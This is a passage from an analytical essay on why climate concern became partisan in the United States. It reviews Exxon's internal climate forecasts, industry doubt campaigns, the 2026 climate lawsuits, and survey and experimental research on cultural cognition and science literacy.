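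- This neglect, together with badly designed proposals such as the BTU tax and Kyoto, gave fossil fuel companies the opportunity to ally with Republicans.

*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, a mock peer review posted on the discussion site LessWrong, finds very little support for Heninger's claim that environmentalists could have built relationships with Republicans, and none for his claim that they worked exclusively with Democrats. According to the review, the evidence of an alliance consists mostly of actions by Gore and Clinton, who were politicians, not leaders of the environmental movement. The review also objects that Heninger never specifies what the movement should have done differently or what would have followed, and that he reaches his conclusion mainly by eliminating other explanations, which is risky when the causes are so intertwined. The reviewer does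 find it somewhat persuasive that Gore and Clinton were partly to blame.

The review also proposes a rival explanation, that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had irreconcilable interests and were each powerful enough to win a major party's support. On this account, the conflict broke out in the 1990s because that was when governments first proposed policies that would seriously reduce the companies' profits.

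The Senate debate of 1992 supports the reviewer's view on contingency. People can change their behaviour when circumstances change, even if their beliefs stay the same. Republicans who disliked regulation had little reason to oppose a convention without binding targets, but much more reason to oppose the BTU tax and Kyoto. Reagan's support for the ozone treaty does show that small-government conservatives could accept binding limits on a pollutant, but that pollutant mattered far less to the economy than fossil fuels do.

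The evidence on alliances is more mixed, and some of it suggests an earlier date than Heninger's. Karol reports that the League of Conservation Voters endorsed Jimmy Carter in 1980 because it saw Reagan as a threat, and that the Sierra Club, another large environmental group, endorsed Walter Mondale in 1984. Both groups have backed every Democratic presidential nominee since. This alliance began before most Americans had heard of global warming, and it was partly a response to what Republicans were doing. Environmentalists also sought Republican support. The League of Conservation Voters' *Global Climate Protection Act* (1992) describes the group asking members of Congress to cosponsor a bill to hold carbon dioxide emissions at the 1990 level. One of the bill's three main sponsors was Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican from New York. Asking for cosponsors takes much less work than cultivating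 allies, but it contradicts the claim that the movement worked with only one party.

Heninger may also exaggerate how open conservatives still were. He dates the first sceptical publication by a major conservative think tank to 1991, but the Heritage paper came out in February 1990. That paper argued for delay and more research, but it also said the country should be very concerned if the forecasts proved right, so its author may still have had an open mind. The companies already leaned Republican before the BTU tax and Kyoto, the proposals that supposedly gave them their opening. In 1990, according to Karol, oil and gas donors gave 62% of their contributions to Republicans and coal donors gave 59%, although Democrats controlled Congress and commercial banks split their money almost evenly. The lean grew much stronger afterwards, so the two proposals may have sped up an alliance that was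 already forming.

The reviewer's clash-of-interests explanation accounts well for the timing, but less well for why the conflict became one between parties, since Byrd, the unions and dozens of House Democrats all sided with the companies at one time or another. In 1971–72 energy and mining employed a slightly larger share of people in Democratic constituencies than in Republican ones (0.40% against 0.27%). By 2015–16 the Republican share was three times the Democratic one (0.74% against 0.24%). Much of that reversal came from white Southerners, including voters in the oil states, moving into the Republican Party, a shift Karol attributes mainly to causes other than the environment. A conflict that would once have split each party internally thus became one between the parties.

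Karol compared senators of different parties who represented the same state, and so the same voters and industries. The gap in their environmental scores grew about as wide as the gap in the Senate as a whole, so geography cannot fully explain the partisan divide. Party membership was shaping their votes, whether through donors, primary voters, activists or the senators' own convictions.

A fight over binding limits on fossil fuels was therefore probably coming whatever environmentalists did, and there is little evidence that more outreach in 1990 would have prevented it. It was less certain how completely the fight would follow party lines. Heninger believes events could have gone differently, and the best support for that view may come from 2008, long after the period he had in mind. If McCain had won, Republican voters would have heard the case for cap and trade from a president of their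 own party. Many Republicans in Congress would have fought him, but if the elite-cue explanation is right, fewer Republican voters would have turned against the policy or the science.

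## Industry and think-tank campaigns to create doubt

Fossil fuel companies began preparing for a fight over emission limits before Congress had voted on any. Journalists, congressional investigators and state prosecutors have since obtained many of the companies' internal documents, which record what their scientists knew and what their strategists planned. These campaigns can explain the party gap only if doubt spread from the companies and their allies to newspapers and congressional hearings, then to Republican leaders, and finally to voters. There is much better evidence for the early steps than for the last one, from Republican leaders to voters.

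### Exxon's projections and its public statements

Exxon started its own climate research in the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists and found 16 forecasts of global temperature, dating from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academic partners.

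Ten of Exxon's 16 forecasts were statistically consistent with the warming that followed, while four were too low and two were too high. A forecast with wide error bars passes this test more easily, so the researchers also gave each forecast a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than predicting no change. The company's forecasts averaged 67%, about the same as the 69% average for 18 academic and government forecasts from the same decades. The three scenarios that Hansen showed Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

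Exxon's executives often told the public something different. The first comparison below comes from *Brief of Amici Curiae*, which Brulle, Franta and colleagues (2026) filed at the Supreme Court in support of a county suing the company. The others come from Supran and colleagues.

| Subject | What company scientists reported | What the company said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific agreement | 1982: there was "a clear scientific consensus" on the climatic effects of more carbon dioxide | 1996: the evidence that humans affected the climate was "inconclusive" |
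| When the human effect would show | 1979–85: around the year 2000, give or take five years | 2004: scientific uncertainties still limited any judgment of the human role |
| Usefulness of models | 1982: a projection implied 1.3°C more warming at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 450 | 2015: the models were not good enough to compare those two levels |
| Global cooling | 1977: carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in 150,000 years | 2001: people in the 1970s had been concerned about global cooling |

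Some of the scientists also discussed catastrophe. Brulle and colleagues cite a 1981 memo in which Roger Cohen, who directed an Exxon laboratory, warned of consequences that could be "catastrophic" for a substantial part of the world's population. Cohen agreed that the effects in 2030 would most likely be "well short of catastrophic", but thought it distinctly possible that catastrophe would come later. He made this tail-risk argument inside an oil company almost three decades before Weitzman published his.

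Five of the 12 documents that contained Exxon's forecasts were peer-reviewed papers, including the one with the highest score, so the company did not keep its science secret. But its executives' public statements contradicted its scientists' conclusions. This contradiction is easy to overstate by confusing Exxon with Mobil, which was a separate company until the two merged in 1999. In 2017 Supran and Oreskes compared Exxon's research with Mobil's newspaper advertisements, but a Mobil advertisement from 1997 cannot show that Exxon contradicted itself. The 1996 statement is better evidence because it was made by Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive.

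Two of the three researchers, Supran and Oreskes, have given expert help to plaintiffs in some of the climate lawsuits, and both signed the Supreme Court brief. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check their work, which anyone can do because the documents and temperature records are public.

### The Global Climate Coalition and the 1998 plan

According to *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022), companies set up the Global Climate Coalition, the industry's first large American climate lobby, in June 1989 in response to what they considered a "very alarmist presentation" by Hansen the previous summer. They had also just seen governments impose compulsory cuts on ozone-depleting chemicals. The Coalition started with 16 organisations inside the National Association of Manufacturers and had 79 by June 1991. Oil and gas companies averaged only 15% of the membership, a smaller share than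 electric utilities or the coal, steel and rail group. However, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, represented all the major oil companies from the start.

Within weeks the Coalition published a commissioned study forecasting that a proposal to cut carbon emissions by 20% by 2000 would raise the cost of power by 20% for industry and 15% for households. By the end of 1990 the Coalition's witnesses had settled on the three arguments they would repeat to Congress for years: the science was uncertain, cuts would damage the economy, and developing countries must accept limits too. The Senate's 1997 resolution against a Kyoto-style treaty was based on the last two. Unions and coal-state Democrats had their own reasons to make the same demands, so the resolution does not prove that the Coalition persuaded the Senate.

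The clearest evidence of bad faith is that the Coalition removed two passages from its primer on climate science before publishing it. Brulle and colleagues report that the draft described the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect as "well established" and beyond denial, and conceded that rival theories offered no convincing case against it. In November 1996 the Coalition told the public that any human contribution to the observed warming was probably "very small". The Coalition had this knowledge and made the public claim in the same year, which is rarely true in the Exxon comparisons.

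The Coalition's tax filings, which begin in 1994, show total spending of $8.3 million up to 2001, with a peak of just over $2 million in 1997. Other groups spent more. The Global Climate Information Project, a separate industry alliance, reportedly spent $13 million on an advertising campaign against the Kyoto treaty in the autumn of 1997.

After Kyoto, the American Petroleum Institute brought together a team that included people from Exxon and the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank. In April 1998 the team drafted a communications plan that defined "victory" as the point when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and this recognition became part of the "conventional wisdom". To achieve this, the team proposed to recruit and promote scientists who appeared independent. Ten years earlier, Exxon's spokesman Joseph Carlson had similarly advised the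 company in a memo to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science.

The plan is good evidence of what its drafters wanted, but not that anyone funded it or carried it out. Payment records are more useful. According to Brulle and colleagues, Exxon gave at least $37 million between 1998 and 2019 to groups that disputed climate science or opposed climate policy. They also write that fossil fuel interests paid more than $1.2 million to Wei-Hock Soon, a researcher who attributed recent warming mainly to the sun, and that he failed to disclose the money in at least 11 publications. A Mobil climate expert had already judged the solar theory unpersuasive in the 1990s.

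### The companies' replies and the lawsuits in 2026

When journalists published the Exxon papers in 2015, the company denied that they conflicted with its position (Insurance Journal, 2018). Since 2017, states, cities and counties have sued Exxon and other companies, often borrowing from the 1990s cases against tobacco companies. More than two dozen of these suits are pending. None had reached trial as of September 2026, according to Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case Against Exxon*.

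In a related case, New York's attorney general accused Exxon of defrauding investors by hiding the true cost of climate regulation, but a state judge dismissed the suit in December 2019 (Stempel, 2021). The case concerned what Exxon had told shareholders about its accounting, so the judge did not have to decide whether the company had misled the public about the climate.

The suits now depend on the Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 5 October 2026 in a case that the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, brought against Exxon and Suncor in 2018. The companies' main defence is that the Constitution and the Clean Air Act bar state courts from hearing claims about global emissions (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). The Trump administration supports the companies. Boulder's lawyer replied that the case was about deception, but several justices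 kept treating it as a dispute over pollution that crosses state lines. Some justices, including the conservative Clarence Thomas, also asked whether the Court could take the case before Colorado's courts had finished with it.

Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in an oil company, has withdrawn from the case. The remaining eight justices could split evenly, which would leave in place the Colorado ruling that let Boulder proceed. The Court had not ruled by early December, and Mondaq expects a decision by mid-2027.

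Meanwhile, on 2 November, an Oregon state judge denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss a suit by Multnomah County (2026), which seeks over $51 billion. She accepted that the suit was about misrepresentation and that emissions were only a link between the alleged deception and the damage. A judge at this stage asks whether the allegations would amount to a valid claim if they were true, so she did not rule on whether they are.

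Massachusetts's case against ExxonMobil may produce more evidence. In October, Kusnetz (2026) reported in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* that the state's filings included previously undisclosed internal documents. Exxon had complained in April that the state wanted to question its witnesses about hundreds of topics, some nearly 50 years old, and called this a "massive fishing expedition" (Manganis, 2026, *Exxon Rips Mass. AG For Greenwash 'Fishing Expedition'*). A consumer fraud case against Exxon in Connecticut has also reached the stage at which each side must hand over evidence.

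The litigation has become partisan. Democratic attorneys general began the main state investigations of Exxon, and in September 2026 Republicans in Congress introduced bills to protect fossil fuel companies from such suits. Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would not show what caused the party gap, because they need to prove that deception increased fuel sales and caused damage, not that it changed Republicans' minds more than Democrats'.

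### From funding to published claims

Some of the doubt began without oil money. Three physicists founded the Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. In 1989 it issued a report suggesting that the sun could explain much of the recent warming, and its founders briefed officials in the Bush White House. The institute was then funded mainly by conservative foundations. Oreskes and Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), trace the founders' scepticism to anti-communism and a fear that environmental problems would justify government control of the economy. If they are right, some of the people who supplied the doubt were acting on the same dislike of regulation that researchers on cultural cognition and solution aversion attribute to ordinary conservatives.

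McCright and Dunlap's *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (2000) analysed 224 documents on global warming that 14 conservative think tanks circulated between 1990 and 1997. Attacks on the evidence for warming appeared in 71% of them, and arguments that action would do more harm than good appeared in 62%. Most of the documents date from 1996 and 1997, as the Kyoto negotiations approached, which suggests that the threat of binding limits prompted much of the output.

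Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman (2008), in *The Organisation of Denial*, looked at 141 English-language books published between 1972 and 2005 that played down environmental problems. They found that 92% were published by a conservative think tank or written by someone affiliated with one. The books covered many subjects besides climate, and these links do not show who approached whom. A think tank might commission a sceptical book or offer a post to someone who had already written one.

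Brulle's *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014) examined the tax records of 91 organisations that opposed climate action and found that their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year from 2003 to 2010. This was their total income, which also paid for work on taxes, health care, schools and other issues, and the records do not show how much went to climate. The figure has been widely misquoted, including by some newspapers that reported it as spending on climate denial. The $37 million from Exxon comes to about $1.7 million a year, or roughly 0.2% of that income. Most of these organisations would probably have existed without Exxon, although a small grant can pay for a climate programme that a think tank would not otherwise have run.

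Farrell's *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016) is the best attempt to connect funding with what sceptical organisations wrote. Farrell collected 40,785 texts produced by 164 of these organisations between 1993 and 2013, and used a computer program to sort their vocabulary into topics. Organisations that had received money from Exxon or the Koch family's foundations wrote more of the polarising material, and their choice of topics changed over time in ways that the other organisations' did not. This is a correlation, so Exxon and the Kochs may have influenced what the groups wrote, or they may have funded groups that were already writing such material.

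### From claims to newspapers, Congress and the party

Sceptics reached general readers through ordinary newspapers. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Boykoff and Boykoff analysed a random sample of 636 articles on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal. They found that 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural. Another 35% stressed the human contribution but still presented both sides. They blame the journalistic habit of quoting two sides in any dispute, which industry could exploit.

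Congress also began to hear more from the few sceptics. McCright's *The Social Bases of Climate Change Knowledge, Concern, and Policy Support* refers to about a dozen scientists whom the industry and the think tanks promoted. McCright and Dunlap counted the scientists who testified at hearings on global warming from 1990 to 1997 in *Defeating Kyoto* (2003). After Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 election, committees held fewer hearings and invited about as many sceptics as mainstream climate scientists.

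The invitations are firm evidence that sceptical claims reached party leaders, but they leave it less clear how much the think tanks influenced those leaders. The invitations multiplied because Republicans had taken over the committees. Politicians who already opposed energy taxes may have sought experts who would support them, in which case the think tanks were meeting an existing demand.

In a 2002 memo, the pollster Frank Luntz warned Republicans that if voters came to believe the science was settled, their views on warming would change accordingly. He therefore advised the party to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". Conservatives had already been using this strategy for years, and Luntz acknowledged that the scientific debate was closing against them. He also preferred the phrase "climate change" because "global warming" had "catastrophic connotations".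 In 2019 he told a Senate committee that he had been wrong.

In 2008, Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group founded by the brothers Charles and David Koch, began asking politicians to sign a pledge to oppose any climate legislation that would bring a net increase in government revenue. The Investigative Reporting Workshop, a journalism centre, counted 411 officeholders who had signed by 2013, including 76 of the 85 new Republicans elected to the House in 2010. The pledge did not mention science, so a signatory could accept every finding about warming and even support a carbon tax like Bob Inglis's, which would have raised no net revenue. Its main effect was probably to make negotiating politically riskier.

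### From party leaders to voters

Researchers mostly infer the campaigns' effect on public opinion. In his 2009 article, McCright wrote only that it "seems reasonable to expect" that conflict between elites would show up in the public's views. His polls showed the expected party difference, but they did not record which sceptical claims respondents had heard. Nobody has followed a group of voters from the 1990s and measured how much of the campaigns' material reached them or how it affected them.

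The closest thing to a test of whether industry campaigns create doubt came in the autumn of 1997, when industry advertised heavily against Kyoto while the Clinton administration campaigned for it. Only strong Republicans became more doubtful about future warming, so the advertisements may have worked mainly on people who were already receptive. But the small surveys by Krosnick and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the advertisements from a reaction against Clinton and Gore.

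Timing is a more serious difficulty. Most of the growth in the party gap came after the Coalition closed in 2001 or 2002, and the big newspapers had largely given up false balance by the middle of the decade. Grist quotes Brulle as saying that the Coalition achieved "enormous success" and set a template for others, and dozens of groups did carry on its work, some with money from Exxon. This can account for continued Republican doubt, but not for the growth in the gap since 2010, nearly all of which came from Democrats becoming more convinced.

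The 1998 plan aimed to make doubt conventional wisdom among average citizens, and it failed to do so. The campaigns probably mattered more as a source of arguments and experts for politicians and activists who already disliked emission limits. A Republican who turned against cap and trade in 2009 could reject an expensive remedy without admitting to ignoring a real danger, because twenty years of reports, testimony and advertisements had supplied arguments for doubting the danger itself.

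## Worldview, science knowledge and concern about climate change

Many of the sceptics' arguments were technical. People who know some science can follow such arguments more easily, but they can also spot the flaws more easily, so it is hard to predict whether knowledge will narrow or widen the party gap. The best-known evidence comes from the 2012 study in which Kahan and colleagues tested the science comprehension thesis against cultural cognition.

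### The survey of 1,540 Americans

Kahan and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,540 adults online in January 2010, near the low point of Republican belief in global warming. People rated how much risk climate change posed to human health, safety or prosperity, from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). The average was 5.7, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 3.4. A single rating does not separate how likely harm is from how severe it would be, so someone who fears an unlikely catastrophe may give the same number as someone who expects certain but moderate damage.

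Each person also answered 22 test questions, none of them about the climate. Eight covered basic physics and biology. For example, 62% of people knew that electrons are smaller than atoms. The other 14 measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. They ranged from picking the largest of several disease risks, which most people could do, to working out what a positive mammogram implies, which only 3% could. Kahan and colleagues combined the two sets into one scale of science literacy and numeracy.

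Concern fell very slightly as test scores rose, contrary to the science comprehension thesis. Its correlation was −0.05 with science literacy and −0.09 with numeracy, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no relationship. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, calculated that the less concerned people answered an average of 12.6 questions correctly and the more concerned people 12.3, and called the difference trivial.

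Worldview made a much larger difference. Hierarchical individualists gave climate change an average rating of 3.15, and egalitarian communitarians gave it 7.4. Ignorance cannot explain this gap, because the hierarchical individualists did slightly better on both parts of the test. Within each group, concern was only weakly related to test scores. It rose with scores among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12).

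### How the gap changes with knowledge

To test whether the gap depended on knowledge, Kahan and colleagues used a regression, an equation that predicts each person's rating from several measurements at once. A simple regression assumes that hierarchy has the same effect on everyone. Adding an interaction term, which multiplies two of the measurements together, allows the effect of hierarchy to grow or shrink as knowledge increases. Their equation is:

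concern = −0.04K − 0.46H − 0.30I − 0.05(H × K) − 0.02(I × K)

K is the test score, H is hierarchy and I is individualism. All three, like concern, are measured in standard deviations above or below average. A hierarchical individualist one standard deviation above average on both scales has H and I equal to 1, so the equation reduces to −0.76 − 0.11K. For an egalitarian communitarian one standard deviation below average on both, H and I are −1, and it reduces to 0.76 + 0.03K. Multiplying by 3.4 and adding 5.7 converts the results back to the 0 to 10 scale.

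| Test score | Egalitarian communitarian | Hierarchical individualist | Gap (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (K = −1) | 8.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Average (K = 0) | 8.3 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| High (K = 1) | 8.4 | 2.7 | 5.6 |

These gaps are wider than the gap between the group averages because they describe people with fairly strong worldviews, while many members of each group are closer to the middle. The gap grows by about one point from low to high scores, and roughly four fifths of that growth comes from lower concern among hierarchical individualists.

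Among people with low knowledge scores, the gap is already 4.7 points, so most of the disagreement has nothing to do with knowledge. The published test statistics imply that the two worldview scales account for about 29% of the variation in people's ratings, and that the interaction terms add about 0.3%. The interaction only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, as chance alone would produce one this large about 4.5% of the time.

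The phrase "polarizing impact" in the paper's title suggests that knowledge causes division, which a survey taken once cannot establish. The Cultural Cognition Project itself denies that science literacy causes the conflict, and blames the hostile cultural meanings that climate change has acquired. People who follow politics closely may pick up both more science and more party cues than other people do. Careless answers could also produce the pattern, because someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test and, on average, give a rating near the middle of the scale, which makes the gap look smaller among low scorers. To find out whether able people use their skill to defend their side, researchers have to give everyone the same evidence, as Kahan did in a later experiment on numeracy.

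The same survey asked about nuclear power, and people with higher scores worried less about it whatever their worldview. The gap between the two groups still widened as scores rose, from about 1.5 points to 2.6, because concern fell faster among hierarchical individualists.

### Education and party

McCright and Dunlap looked for a similar pattern in the Gallup polls of 2001 to 2010, using education and respondents' own ratings of how well they understood global warming. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who thought the effects of warming had already begun.

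| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college degree | 59% | 40% | 19 points |
| College degree | 79% | 45% | 34 points |
| Understand the issue less than very well | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
| Understand the issue very well | 79% | 37% | 42 points |

Republicans with degrees were slightly more likely than other Republicans to accept that warming had begun. The partisan gap was still wider among people with degrees, because a degree was associated with a much larger increase in acceptance among Democrats. Among Republicans, only self-reported understanding was associated with less belief, and it is a poor measure of knowledge. A Republican who has heard a lot of sceptical commentary may honestly report understanding the issue very well. McCright and Dunlap see the results as support for the elite-cue explanation.

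The coefficients in McCright and Dunlap's model of who worries "a great deal" about climate change imply that more education went with less worry in both parties, though the drop was smaller among Democrats. McCright and Dunlap nevertheless describe education's effect on belief and concern as positive for Democrats. The model controls for how well people say they understand the issue, so it may miss some of education's effect. Even so, a degree seems to have made Democrats more likely to accept that warming had begun, but not more worried about it.

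More education is also associated with a wider political gap on subjects other than climate change. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, examined six scientific issues using 2006 and 2010 data from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. They measured education in three ways: highest qualification, whether the person had taken science courses at both high school and college, and a science literacy score from 0 to 11. The table shows, for each measure, the issues on which the gap between liberals and conservatives was clearly wider among people with more education.

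| Issue | People in the main analysis | Highest qualification | Science courses | Science literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | 2,058 | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| Stem cell research | 985 | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | Wider | Wider | No clear change |
| Climate change | 141 | No clear change | Wider | Wider |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
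| Genetically modified food | 835 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The climate result is the weakest of the four positive ones because it comes from only 141 people. They were also told to assume that climate change was happening before rating their concern, which may have confused those who thought it was not.

The two issues on which education did not polarize opinion, genetically modified food and nanotechnology, are more informative. Both were controversial, but liberals and conservatives did not differ on them. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people are more likely to know when their political or religious group has taken a side, and so what they are supposed to think. Their data fit two other explanations equally well. Educated people may be better at defending a conclusion they already favour, or their confidence may grow faster than their knowledge.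 On the five issues where the analysis could include trust in the scientific community, people who trusted scientists more were more likely to accept their findings, whatever their politics or education.

### How often the pattern appears

In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres object that researchers have drawn general conclusions about science and politics from a few unusual issues. They surveyed two samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) on 17 subjects that a separate group had rated as politically divisive, including vaccines, nuclear power, homeopathy and sex differences. They measured cognitive sophistication with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, questions about willingness to change one's mind in response to evidence, and a task in which people judged how profound randomly generated sentences were.

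According to Pennycook and colleagues, identity-protective reasoning predicts that greater sophistication will make Democrats more likely to accept a politically charged finding and Republicans less likely. Three issues showed this pattern in the second sample (global warming, evolution and the Big Bang), and none did in the first. On global warming, the correlation between sophistication and belief was 0.30 and 0.40 among Democrats in the two samples, and −0.04 and −0.16 among Republicans. Across all 17 issues, both parties and both samples, sophistication was associated with accepting the scientific view in 40 of 68 comparisons and with rejecting it in only six.

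This test may be too strict. If ability helps Republicans both understand climate science and argue against it, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero, as in the first sample. A separate problem is that nearly half of the second sample failed at least one attention check. Pennycook and colleagues had planned to exclude these people but kept them, and report that the correlations were very similar among those who passed.

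They also ran two experiments on climate change. Participants rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with six arguments, three arguing that humans are causing climate change and three disputing it. Half the participants were first told to view the information "through a political lens". The results of the second and larger experiment, with 911 people, imply the following gaps in agreement between arguments that suited a person's party and arguments that did not.

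| Score on the reasoning puzzles | No instruction | Told to use a political lens |
|---|---|---|
| None correct | 6 points | 16 points |
| All correct | 38 points | 21 points |

Without the instruction to think politically, the best reasoners were far more divided than the worst, as the surveys suggest they would be. The instruction made poor reasoners more partisan and good reasoners less so, which is the opposite of what Pennycook and colleagues thought identity-protective reasoning would predict. The smaller experiment gave similar but less clear results. Neither result rules out identity protection, because following an experimenter's request to think politically is different from fearing the loss of one's friends. Good reasoners may also have taken the request as a hint that partisan thinking was a mistake. But the experiments do undermine the idea that stronger political motives always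 divide good reasoners more.

Pennycook and colleagues' results therefore give good reason to doubt that science education generally makes Americans more partisan. But in both samples and both experiments, they found that the partisan gap on climate change was wider among more able people, so there is much less reason to doubt that pattern. Climate change was also one of the few subjects on which party predicted opinion far better than science knowledge did.

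### Whether worldview differs from ideology

The psychologist Sander van der Linden has criticised cultural cognition as circular and argued that its worldviews overlap with ordinary political ideology. The charge of circularity has some merit, because the worldview scales include questions about political opinions, and their correlation with concern about climate change may show only that such opinions tend to occur together.

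In the 2012 data, party and liberal–conservative ideology together account for 24% of the variation in concern about climate change, the two worldview scales account for 31%, and all four measures account for 35%. Roughly 20 percentage points are therefore shared between politics and worldview, while 11 belong to worldview alone and 4 to party and ideology alone. Kahan and colleagues take this as evidence that worldview identifies the opposing sides more precisely. But they measured worldview with 12 questions and politics with only two. Longer questionnaires usually give more accurate scores, so some of worldview's advantage may come from better measurement.

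In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural vs. ideological cognition, part 3*, Kahan treats worldview, party and ideology as imperfect indicators of an underlying disposition, and says researchers should choose whichever suits their purpose. He disavows the claim that culture matters more than ideology, and says that asking why he uses one instead of the other is often "ill-posed". This reasonably answers the objection about overlap, but it does not remove the circularity. A correlation between that disposition and concern cannot show whether the disposition affects concern through loyalty to a group, trust in party leaders or dislike of regulation.

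The gap may be wider among people who know more science because they also follow politics more closely. People who follow politics tend to hold more consistent opinions on many subjects, and they probably also do better on tests of general knowledge. Their ratings of climate risk would then match their other political views more closely, even if they had never used their scientific knowledge to defend those views. The wider gap may therefore be weaker evidence for cultural cognition than it seems, although overlap between political opinions does not by itself predict it.

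Kahan and his co-author Katherine Carpenter debated a related question with van der Linden, Maibach, Cook and five other researchers in the journal *Nature Climate Change*. *Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma* (van der Linden et al., 2017) argued that motivated reasoning is itself a mental shortcut, so it makes little sense to set cultural motives against the limits of human reasoning. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work on mental shortcuts inspired much of the science comprehension thesis, had made a similar point. The Cultural Cognition Project's account of a 2012 lecture reports his view that people often use slow, deliberate thought to defend conclusions they have already reached by intuition.

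Van der Linden and colleagues also cited research in which people who knew more about the climate in particular saw greater risk, even after allowing for their values. Kahan and Carpenter replied that a National Academy of Sciences report had called it "wrong" to blame political conflict on public ignorance of science. Both may be right. Ignorance cannot explain why two groups with nearly equal test scores disagree so strongly, yet learning about the climate could still raise concern in both. The 2012 survey could not test whether it does because it included no questions about climate science. Kahan later wrote a test designed to separate what people know about the climate from which side they are on.

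### Tests in other countries

*Truth over identity* (2022) tested whether knowledge also widens the gap between people with opposing values outside the United States, using data on 44,378 people in 21 European countries, Russia and Israel. Egalitarians, communitarians and people on the left were more concerned about climate change, as Kahan would predict, but the correlations ranged only from 0.01 to 0.13. Cultural cognition, broadly defined, accounted for about 4% of the variation in climate beliefs. Some of the difference from the American figure of 31% may come from the measures, because the study used existing survey data instead of Kahan's own scales.

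The results on education are harder to attribute to measurement. More educated people were more likely to accept climate change whatever their politics, and the political gap was not widest among them. Another international study found a pattern closer to the American one. According to PsyPost's *The link between education and support for climate change is weaker among right-wing people in developed countries*, Gabriela Czarnek and two colleagues found that right-wing ideology reduces the effect of education on climate beliefs in more developed countries. A smaller effect among people on the right would still widen the political gap as education rises, much as it did among Republicans with degrees in the Gallup polls.

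Cologna (2025) found that the relationship between political orientation and trust in scientists varied by country, and emphasised that distrust comes partly from a preference for some social groups to dominate others. That preference resembles what Kahan's hierarchy scale measures, and that scale was the stronger of his two predictors. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), which van der Linden co-wrote, tested the effect of telling people that scientists agree humans are changing the climate. Among 10,527 participants, the message substantially corrected mistaken ideas about what scientists think but only slightly increased belief in climate change.

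## Experiments on how people judge climate evidence

Telling people that scientists agree can persuade them only if they accept those scientists as experts. Surveys are a poor way to find out how people decide who is an expert, because hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians have usually heard different scientists and different arguments. In an experiment, researchers can show everyone the same scientist or table of results and vary only one detail.

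### Who counts as an expert

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, had roughly 1,500 American adults imagine that a friend was reading a book by a climate scientist. Everyone saw the same fictional man, with a doctorate from an elite university, a professorship and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Only his opinion varied between the excerpts they read, in which he either called human-caused warming an established danger or said it was too early to conclude that. Participants then judged whether he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

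When the scientist warned of danger, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When he played the danger down, hierarchical individualists were more likely to accept him. For people with strong worldviews, the researchers estimated a gap of more than 70 percentage points when he warned of danger, and more than 50 in the opposite direction when he played it down. They found a similar reversal with experts on nuclear waste and concealed handguns.

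Only the man's opinion changed, so it must have caused the difference. This helps explain how people on both sides can sincerely believe that science supports them. The result does not show that participants were protecting their standing in a group, since their existing beliefs could also explain it. Most people would think less of a doctor who recommended smoking, because they are already sure that smoking is harmful. Someone who is sure that the climate is safe may judge an alarmed climate scientist in the same way.

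*Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (van der Linden, 2017), a reply to Kahan, argues that messages about scientific agreement generally have not pushed the two sides further apart, as would be expected if people discount experts who disagree with them. Perhaps people find one scientist easier to dismiss than nearly all of them.

### The same warning with a different remedy

If hierarchical individualists resist climate science because they see it as a condemnation of industry, they should resist it less when the proposed remedy shows the value of industry. Geoengineering, the deliberate, large-scale effort to offset warming, is one such remedy. Examples include machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air and ships that spray clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) tested this prediction in *Geoengineering and Climate Change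 Polarization* with about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England.

Each person first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists demanded a stricter limit on carbon dioxide, and the pictures showed smokestacks and a "Save the climate" banner. In another, scientists called for investment in geoengineering, and the pictures showed the machines. The third, a control, was about property developers paying for traffic lights.

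Everyone then read the same article, which the researchers had put together from real studies. It warned that even if countries adopted limits on emissions, the sea would submerge coastal regions, droughts like the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s would strike several continents, and the risks would last well over 1,000 years. People rated how convincing the research was and whether its authors were biased.

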